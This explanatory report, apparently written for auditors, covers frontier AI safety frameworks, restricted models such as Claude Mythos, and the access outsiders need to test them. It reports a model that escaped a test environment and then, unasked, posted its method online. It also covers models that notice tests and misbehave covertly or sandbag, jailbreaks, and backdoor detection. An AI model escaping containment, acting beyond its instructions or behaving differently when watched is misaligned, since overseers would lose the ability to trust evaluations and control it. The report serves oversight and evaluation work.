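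| Anthropic | 75% | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Version 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Roughly; the yearly procedural review remains |
| OpenAI | 50% | Preparedness Framework 2 | Same version, April 2025 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Probably; reviewers still found no audit mechanism |
| Meta | 10% | Frontier AI Framework | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 7 April 2026 | Probably; the institute still asks Meta to set up audits |
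| xAI | 10% | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Same version | Yes |

Anthropic made the most consequential change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain that the version of 24 February 2026 dropped the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. A footnote in the old policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The new version promises a risk report every three to six months, and outsiders can check whether the reports are published on time. It also adds outside review of risk reports, but only if Anthropic has removed significant material and the model is "highly capable", which Williams and Freund call a very high bar.

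Anthropic's score of 34 percent therefore applies to version 2.2 of its policy, not the current version. The score includes credit for a pause commitment that Anthropic has since withdrawn, and it omits the risk reports that Anthropic has since added.

### Two indexes of disclosure

Two other projects grade companies on more than the text of their frameworks. For the July 2026 edition of one, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public evidence and survey answers, and seven independent experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can see the evidence but, unlike in the SaferAI study, cannot trace a grade back to a particular claim.

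Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3. OpenAI followed with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For information sharing, the area closest to disclosure, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. This area includes publishing the standing instructions that models receive, reporting serious incidents and answering the institute's survey. It also includes endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could therefore lose marks for a political position as well as for withholding facts.

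Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is closer to a count of published facts. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering subjects such as training data, the model itself and its use after release. In the December 2025 edition, the mean score was 41. IBM led with 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, came last with 14. Google and OpenAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The Future of Life Institute later gave both companies a B- for information sharing, but it was measuring a different kind of openness.

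Stanford's mean transparency score fell by 17 points in a year, but the researchers had also made several indicators harder, so the drop does not show that companies disclosed that much less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own reports also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent. The scores are weak evidence about a restricted model from 2026 because they concern older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

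Rankings also depend on the criteria used. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, which gives credit for Meta's explicit descriptions of threats, but lower in the Future of Life Institute's index, which also counts research and testing. Neither ranking shows whether a company kept a particular promise. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

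### Wording that nobody can break

An auditor can test a claim by asking what the company would have to do to break it. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". xAI could leave a dangerous system running without contradicting this sentence. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most companies' passages on pausing. An auditor should mark such claims as uncheckable, even if the surrounding text sounds strict.

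Promises that depend on competitors are harder to classify. In the Meta text that the study scored, the threshold for stopping development applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. To check this, an auditor would need to know what every rival model could do, including unreleased ones. Such clauses also allow standards to fall across companies, because each company that relaxes its safeguards lowers the baseline for the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counters that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

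Edits between versions of a framework can weaken a promise without drawing attention. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it had replaced this with an option to show vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It had also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "may notify". Google DeepMind named three internal councils in version 2.0 of its framework, but only an "appropriate governance function" in version 3.0. In version 3.0 it also removed the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research.

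An auditor can find these changes by comparing the text of dated copies and closely checking verbs, numbers, names and deadlines. The comparison will not show why a company made a change. The company may have learned that its old threshold was badly chosen, or it may have simplified the document while tightening its internal practice. Stelling and colleagues therefore recommend logs that give a reason for each change. Anthropic published long explanations when it dropped its pause commitment, so critics could at least dispute its reasons.

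A framework's grade can also rise after the company weakens a commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic's framework a C+. By July 2026 the grade had risen to B-, although Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment in between. One reviewer thought this had undermined frameworks across the industry. Reviewers also praised the new framework's detail, which may explain the higher grade.

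G42's score of 90 percent for external audits shows a different limit, because it measures the promise of a yearly audit and not whether the audit takes place. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the leading group may find ambitious documents easier to publish because they face less pressure to follow them. Conversely, a company with careful internal practices but a short policy will score badly. An auditor should therefore record the strength of a promise separately from the evidence that the company kept it.

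### The case for flexible wording

Companies have good reason to avoid rigid promises, because they are writing rules for model abilities that do not yet exist and safeguards that nobody has tried. Strict rules can also distort a company's judgement. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, which Anthropic argues gave it an incentive not to do so. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic mostly judges its own progress.

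The acceptable amount of vagueness in a framework depends on its purpose. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a document that helps a company learn to manage new risks. It works badly in a document that regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to, and lawmakers increasingly treat frameworks as binding in this sense.

The argument for flexibility applies mainly to the choice of thresholds and safeguards. It gives a company little reason to hide who makes the final decision, leave reporting dates open or change the framework without explanation. A company may not know in 2026 which safeguard a 2028 model will need, but it can promise to name the person who approves the release and to publish the reasons on the same day. An outsider could check that promise without using the model.

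## Testing a model that is not generally available

Outsiders can use documents to check whether a company published its test results on time, but they need access to the model to check whether the results are right. When access is restricted, the company chooses who can test the model and might contradict it, and nobody else can repeat their tests.

Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented case. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

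### What Anthropic claimed, and whom it admitted

Anthropic claimed in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, almost all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

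Outsiders could inspect only a small part of this evidence. More than 99 percent of the flaws were unpatched on the day of the announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Describing them would have helped attackers, so for many of them Anthropic published a hash of the description instead. Once Anthropic releases a description, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the text has not changed since April. The hash does not prove that the flaw was serious or that the model found it unaided.

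Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic asked them to find and fix flaws in important software, not to check its safety framework. Everyone else got a 244-page system card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published one for a model it did not sell.

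### What British and European authorities could see

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network built by the institute, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

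The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10, it also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had never finished (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). According to the research group Epoch AI, this stronger version is the one Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). The institute's first figures therefore seem to describe a weaker model than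 the partners were using under the same name. Epoch AI adds that some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been looking at scores for the early version.

Most European authorities had no access to the model. Politico asked eight of them in April, and only Germany's cybersecurity office, the BSI, had been in contact with Anthropic, according to Heise's *Anthropic: AI security model only for the USA?*. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that the BSI gained some insight into how the model worked from these talks but could not try it. Anthropic had briefed senior US officials before the announcement, though no binding rule required it to notify any government.

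OpenAI gave the European Commission access to one of its newer models while Anthropic was still withholding access to its own. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. After talks with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered ENISA access. The EU first had to set up secure arrangements, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

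Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5, on 9 June, and within days the US Department of Commerce sent the company an export-control directive. According to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic said that the unpublished directive required it to suspend access for everyone who was not a US national. Anthropic took the model offline and later restored it, with US government approval, for a set of American organisations. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. By then there was a newer version, 5.1, but ENISA still had no access to it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

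### Reproducing the claims with other models

People without access to the model could still check whether other models would find the same flaws, at least the few that Anthropic had described after the software's owners patched them. Stanislav Fort, whose employer AISLE sells an AI system for finding software flaws, reports such a check in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort showed eight small, cheap models the faulty piece of code from Anthropic's best-known example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight spotted it. Only one worked out the full chain of reasoning for the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

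A reader then suggested showing the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort ran six models three times each. Only one correctly judged the code safe every time, and three reported a flaw in every run. Fort accepts that models like these three would give programmers too many false alarms, and says this supports a different claim, that the system around a model matters more than the model.

Critics objected that Fort had made the task too easy. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the small models received detailed hints about where to look and what kind of flaw to expect. Fort had already written that the tests did not show open models finding and exploiting such a flaw on their own. AISLE also published a scanning tool that needs less guidance. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran it on about fifty FreeBSD files with two models that anyone can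 download. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run gave a different result, which shows that a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test with two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both generally available. Vidoc told the models which file to examine and let them decide how to divide it up. In three of five cases, at least one model found the flaw, and in the other two, both reached only partial results. Vidoc, which also sells security tools, did not try to reproduce Anthropic's complete attack on FreeBSD.

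These experiments weaken the claim that finding such flaws requires a restricted model. They provide much less evidence about how well Mythos Preview turns a flaw into a working attack, and they cannot provide any about the thousands of findings that Anthropic kept secret.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks, and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262 percent above the 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of extra searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and curl's lead developer saw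 no sign that the model worked better than earlier tools.

### How companies offer these models in December 2026

Anthropic has since made its Mythos models cheaper and opened them to applicants. It also sells public versions under the name Fable.

| Restricted model | Who can use it | Price per million tokens, input and output | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations | $25 and $125, after free credits | None |
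| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Project Glasswing members at first | $10 and $50 | Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5.2, December 2026 | Organisations that pass a verification programme | From $8 and $40 | Fable 5.2 |

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams now apply through a Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Since October the cyber programme has had three tiers, and teams apply for the one that suits their work. Neither programme is for people who want to audit Anthropic, but in June *Expanding Project Glasswing* named safety testers among the groups Anthropic wanted to admit next.

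Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so outsiders can test more than they could in April. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the safeguards at the June launch. Classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, redirected them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. An outsider could therefore test the public model to learn how the restricted one writes code or whether it deceives users. On the dangerous subjects, those tests would measure the safeguards or Opus rather than the restricted model. Anthropic's main cybersecurity scores for the current generation are for Mythos 5.2, so nobody with access only to Fable can reproduce them.

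OpenAI also restricts access to its models for security work. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for defenders, only to users it had vetted through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Anyone could buy the ordinary GPT-5.4, as Vidoc did, but tests of it do not measure the restricted version. OpenAI has kept the practice for later models. Anthropic's comparison table gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61 percent on a test of complete cyberattacks and Mythos 5.2 76.3 percent, but according to a note the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so an outsider cannot use them to tell which model is more dangerous.

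### The case for restriction, and against it

Restricting access gives defenders time to fix flaws. A flaw stays dangerous until the software's owner writes a fix and users install it, and Anthropic had found thousands at once. The same models also speed up attacks on flaws that are already public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack for a known weakness in Windows. Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the partners, found the risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Epoch AI expects that if access were wide, everyone would have to patch much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

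Fort replies that much of the ability is already public. On this view, restriction mainly holds back defenders and gives one company control of an important defensive tool. But the replications mostly concern finding flaws, and Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in building attacks. An attacker who can already find flaws with a cheap model would still gain from one that exploits them, so restriction can prevent some harm even if Fort is right about finding flaws. The benefit is probably temporary, since competitors are working towards the same abilities.

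Another objection is that developers choose who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. They can choose examiners too. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, studied six developers and found that control over access let the developers favour research that matched their own priorities or threatened their business less. A partner that depends on the model for its own security also has a reason to keep its criticism mild.

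Anthropic could answer that it gave the UK institute access and published the unflattering parts of its own tests. Its system card described an incident in which an early version of the model escaped from a test environment, as instructed, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually be the right place for projects like Glasswing. *After Mythos*, by the policy group ARI, calls the company's restraint responsible but points out that little would compel the next developer to do the same. It recommends independent checks before release.

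Most of this criticism could be addressed without releasing a dangerous model to the public. A government or an independent body could choose the examiners while public access remained closed. Allowing others to repeat the results is harder, because every extra examiner adds to the risk of a leak. Admitting two or three unconnected teams would at least let them check each other's findings.

### Is the gap between insiders and outsiders growing?

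*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that outside researchers and auditors may fall further behind company staff. It gives five causes, starting with the most serious: companies never release their best models, release them late, add safeguards that do not apply to staff, charge too much for heavy use, or keep private the techniques, such as extra training, that get the most out of a model.

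The essay's argument about delay supposes that outsiders always get a model three months after insiders. The ratio between insiders' and outsiders' gains from AI would stay the same if AI's usefulness grew by a constant percentage each month, but it would rise if the growth rate itself rose. The essay illustrates this with a forecasting model of how much AI speeds up software research. In June 2028, insiders would work 2.8 times as fast as people without AI, and outsiders perhaps twice as fast. By February 2029 the figures would be 84 and 9, increasing the insiders' advantage from 1.4-fold to more than ninefold.

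The figures depend on a forecast of explosive progress, and the essay warns that they probably overstate the gap, because outsiders often work on problems where AI helps less than it does with software. Later events also partly contradicted the essay. When it appeared in late June, the public could not buy the strongest models, but by December anyone could use Fable 5.2. A commenter had doubted that companies could keep growing without selling better models, and the essay's author gave only about a 10 percent chance that the Mythos generation would be the last to be sold widely.

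There is more direct evidence for the gap in safeguards. In the discussion below the essay, people at several research groups said that Fable's filters had interrupted legitimate work, including strategy research unrelated to hacking. One participant reported that Apollo, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had no access to Fable without its strict filters on AI research. METR, by contrast, had said publicly that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions before release.

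The essay is mostly about outsiders using models to speed up their own work, but an auditor needs to study the model itself, which can require more access than queries alone. Some in the discussion thought evaluators should keep special access quiet so that companies would not get many similar requests. Others replied that this would also keep evaluators from complaining when they lack access. Disclosure also helps readers of an audit, since a result holds only for the version and filters that the auditor tested.

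### Four routes to evidence

Researcher access programmes give outsiders free or cheaper use of a company's models. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers* listed programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that each offered about $1,000 in credits. It found none at Meta, DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI, although some of these publish model weights that researchers can download. Researchers who received credits still had to follow the standard usage policies, so they could not run any tests that those policies prohibited. The credits were also too small for much large-scale testing. The UK institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network, and one such attempt would cost between $800 and $4,000 at Mythos 5.2's list price. Researchers can use these programmes to study how a public model behaves with its normal filters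 on and to find real failures, but a few tests without failures prove little.

Government institutes can often test a model before release, and their staff can handle dangerous material. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 shows the value of this expertise. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for the faults they find, had found no universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests) in more than 1,000 hours. The UK institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. An institute earns nothing from selling the model, and its report can show what the model is able to do under stated conditions. The report cannot rule out other abilities, since a better method might reveal them. Other outsiders must also trust the report, and an institute without legal powers can test only what the company lends it. In the EU, enforcement powers over such models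 began in August 2026.

Testing through a customer's account shows the product as it actually runs. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but saw no entirely new kinds of flaw. This evidence comes from real work, but the seller chose the organisation that provided it. An ordinary Claude account allows less testing. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, any user may look for flaws in their own code, but the filters may interrupt someone who analyses malware or checks that an attack works.

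A tester with an account can disprove a claim that a filter blocks every request of some kind by finding one counterexample, but can't prove the claim, however many requests are blocked. Anthropic by default stores everything customers send to Mythos models for 30 days. It promised not to train on this data when it introduced the rule, but a tester with a secret set of questions would still be giving them to the company under test.

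Testers can use an older or open model as a substitute for the restricted one. This can show that the test software works and can disprove a claim that only the restricted model has some ability. If the company's previous model already crosses a threshold in its safety framework, testers also have good reason to ask how the newer one could fall below it. But the substitute's scores are a poor guide to the restricted model's, since even two versions of Mythos Preview differed enough to mislead people.

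### Testing without an invitation

The terms of use are the first obstacle for anyone who tests a company's products without its agreement. OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for example, barred users from bypassing its safety measures, much as Meta's and Google's use policies do for Llama and Gemma. OpenAI also barred users from developing competing models with its model's answers, which is a problem for an auditor who wants to train a rival classifier on them. Some software contracts also forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the seller's consent. Lawyers call these DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests in the 1980s displeased Oracle. An auditor who signs up for a restricted model should look for such a clause before starting work.

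The usual penalty for breaking the terms is losing the account. An automated filter cannot distinguish a tester's requests from a criminal's. Harrington and Vermeulen found that companies' enforcement systems could suspend researchers in the middle of an evaluation, and that few companies had an adequate appeals process. Midjourney, for instance, banned the film artist Reid Southen, who had been showing that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. A ban may end the study if the model is restricted, whereas a colleague could continue testing a public model from another account.

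Legal action is rarer but more frightening. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has, and it lets companies sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law narrowly, holding that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken it, because he was entitled to search the database even though his purpose was forbidden. A tester who merely breaks a company's terms is therefore probably not breaking this law. Someone who opens a new account after a ban is in a weaker position, because a federal appeals court held in 2016 that a firm had broken the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

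Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not prevent a company from suing. It also defines such research in terms of security flaws, so it is unclear whether it covers testing whether a model gives biased answers or advice on weapons.

US copyright law adds another risk, because section 1201 forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Every three years, the Library of Congress decides on exemptions. In 2024, researchers asked for one that would cover testing generative AI for bias and other harms. The Library refused after the Copyright Office advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

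*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, had proposed a remedy earlier that year. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for doing so (a technical safe harbour). One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The paper suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension, either of which would mean the company was no longer the only judge of who counts as a researcher.

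Companies have adopted parts of this. In 2024 many of their promises to testers appeared in programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, and Harrington and Vermeulen doubted that these would stop legal risk from deterring research. Some companies now pay outsiders to break a model's safeguards, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but a bounty protects only people who stay within its rules. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published a standard safe-harbour text for good-faith AI research that its customers can adopt.

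Legislators have done less for outside testers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but not an outsider who finds the same danger by testing the product. Companies that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The promise covers evaluators who meet conditions such as leaving users' data alone and following the company's disclosure policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The promise appears in a passage about giving evaluators access, so it may not protect someone who tests without asking.

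## Choosing the depth of access an audit needs

Deeper access usually makes an audit's findings more reliable, but it costs more and exposes more of the company's secrets. The right depth of access to request depends on the claim the auditor is examining. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing outside evaluations to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims.

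A company might claim that its filters block requests for help with nerve agents, that the model could not give such help even without them, that the model does not deceive its users, and that a safety committee approved its release. An auditor can test the filters by sending requests to the finished product. Testing the model's underlying ability requires a version with the filters off. Checking for deception may require examining the model's internal workings, and the auditor can learn what the committee did only from records and staff.

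### From queries to staff interviews

An evaluator with query access alone, often called black-box access, sends prompts and reads the answers. This is enough to find working jailbreaks and dangerous answers the model gives readily, but it is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests, an evaluator who sends 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. Queries also tend to miss backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, because the evaluator would have to happen to include the trigger in a prompt. Little can leak at this level of access, though anyone who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model on them.

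Companies can also remove safeguards by switching off the classifiers and supplying a "helpful-only" model, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. The evaluator can then tell whether a model refuses a request or lacks the ability to fulfil it, and estimate what would happen if the safeguards failed. Many audits also need the version with safeguards, because tests of the unguarded model do not show how well the safeguards work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious evaluator could use an unguarded model in a real cyberattack.

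Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can reveal that a model suspected it was being tested or failed a test on purpose (sandbagging), though it omits any reasoning the model did not write down. A competitor could also train a better imitation from the full text than from the answers alone.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on data that the evaluator chooses. It can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or whose weights anyone can download. It misses abilities that only better data than the evaluator's would bring out. The evaluator's data and methods would help an attacker if they leaked.

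Access to probabilities often comes with fine-tuning. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An evaluator who sees these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear. For answers the evaluator can specify in advance, this largely solves the problem of the 1,000 requests. But Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider can also use the probabilities to help work out the model's size and design.

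White-box access lets evaluators read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would alter the output. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list techniques this allows, such as looking for backdoors in gradient patterns or adding a "steering vector" to the activations to shift the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. These methods can find problems that never show up in ordinary answers, but evaluators can misread the results. The most serious leak would be of the weights, because anyone who steals them has the whole model. Tlaie and Farrell also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

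Even complete access to the weights would not show how the company trained the model. With the training data, an auditor can check which dangerous subjects it covered and whether it included test questions. Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, including intermediate versions of the model, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. Such records could show, for example, that training rewarded deception. They would also give a competitor much of the information needed to build a similar model, and an auditor cannot easily tell whether the records are complete.

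Staff interviews show how people make decisions in practice and help auditors find the right documents. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily." What auditors learn from interviews depends on whom the company lets them meet and how frankly those people speak. Auditors who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

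### Three access levels

Evaluators and companies have lacked a common vocabulary for access arrangements. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, full reasoning, intermediate and helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | Standing instructions, subjects in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
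| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, probabilities and classifier responses | Also detailed test methods and the settings used to run the model | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and the classifiers themselves | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the outside evaluation. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

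The 20 business days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside evaluators have often had much less time, and those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. With so little time, evaluators mostly run existing tests and cannot design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. If a company gives them thousands of pages for a one-week evaluation, they can use little of it.

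More of one kind of access can partly make up for having less of another. Access to a model's output probabilities, for instance, lets an evaluator reach a firm result with fewer test runs and in less time. But an evaluator with every training document and no access to the model's internals would still struggle to find a backdoor.

### What could leak at each depth

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has published a matrix that matches types of access with security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) developed it for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* through three workshops and consultations, with 39 experts in all. The table shows their ratings for six of the risks, with a dash where they gave no rating.

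| Type of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
| Settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
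| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access, not that an attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The project had support from Google and covers only closed models. The matrix also leaves out how much an audit gains from each type of access, so a company could misuse it as a list of reasons to refuse access.

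Changing a model's internals carries the highest overall risk, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Fine-tuning is one such change, so this seems to conflict with Charnock and colleagues' view that AL2, which allows fine-tuning, is unlikely to pose significant security risks. The risk depends largely on which copy the evaluator alters. Tampering with an isolated copy that the company later deletes harms no customers, and Hurel and colleagues themselves recommend isolated fine-tuning.

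Some leaks have had mundane causes. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts are a danger at nearly every depth of access, so the matrix recommends hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically, even for evaluators who can only send queries.

The RUSI paper borrows the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but uses them slightly differently. For instance, it puts a model's full reasoning text at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include it in AL1. An auditor who negotiates access should therefore list each item of access in the agreement instead of citing a level.

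### Models that recognise a test

The main argument for access to internals is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the audit research institute AVERI, warns that a model capable of deception could look harmless to an evaluator and act differently once in use. Several recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, have written in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

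Some experiments require editing a model's reasoning partway through, which an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot do. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to measure how passages about being tested affect covert misbehaviour. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when they removed such passages, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted them.

Written reasoning may also miss much of a model's test recognition. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test recognition in 6.5 percent of cases, while test recognition appeared in the model's written output in only 0.8 percent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test recognition in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

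Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have at least the full reasoning text, activations, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and all relevant tools. If a company has a way to make its model less aware of tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have that too. It thinks they should have the same access as the company's own testers unless the company can show that they don't need it.

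These findings support some of the demands better than others. The o3 experiment required control over the model's reasoning text, not its activations or weights. The case for access to activations rests mostly on Anthropic's work, which relies on interpreting those activations to tell whether the model recognises a test. Suppressing an internal pattern might also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. Apollo earns its income from such evaluations and would benefit from wider access, but outsiders can hardly check Anthropic's results without the access Apollo is asking for.

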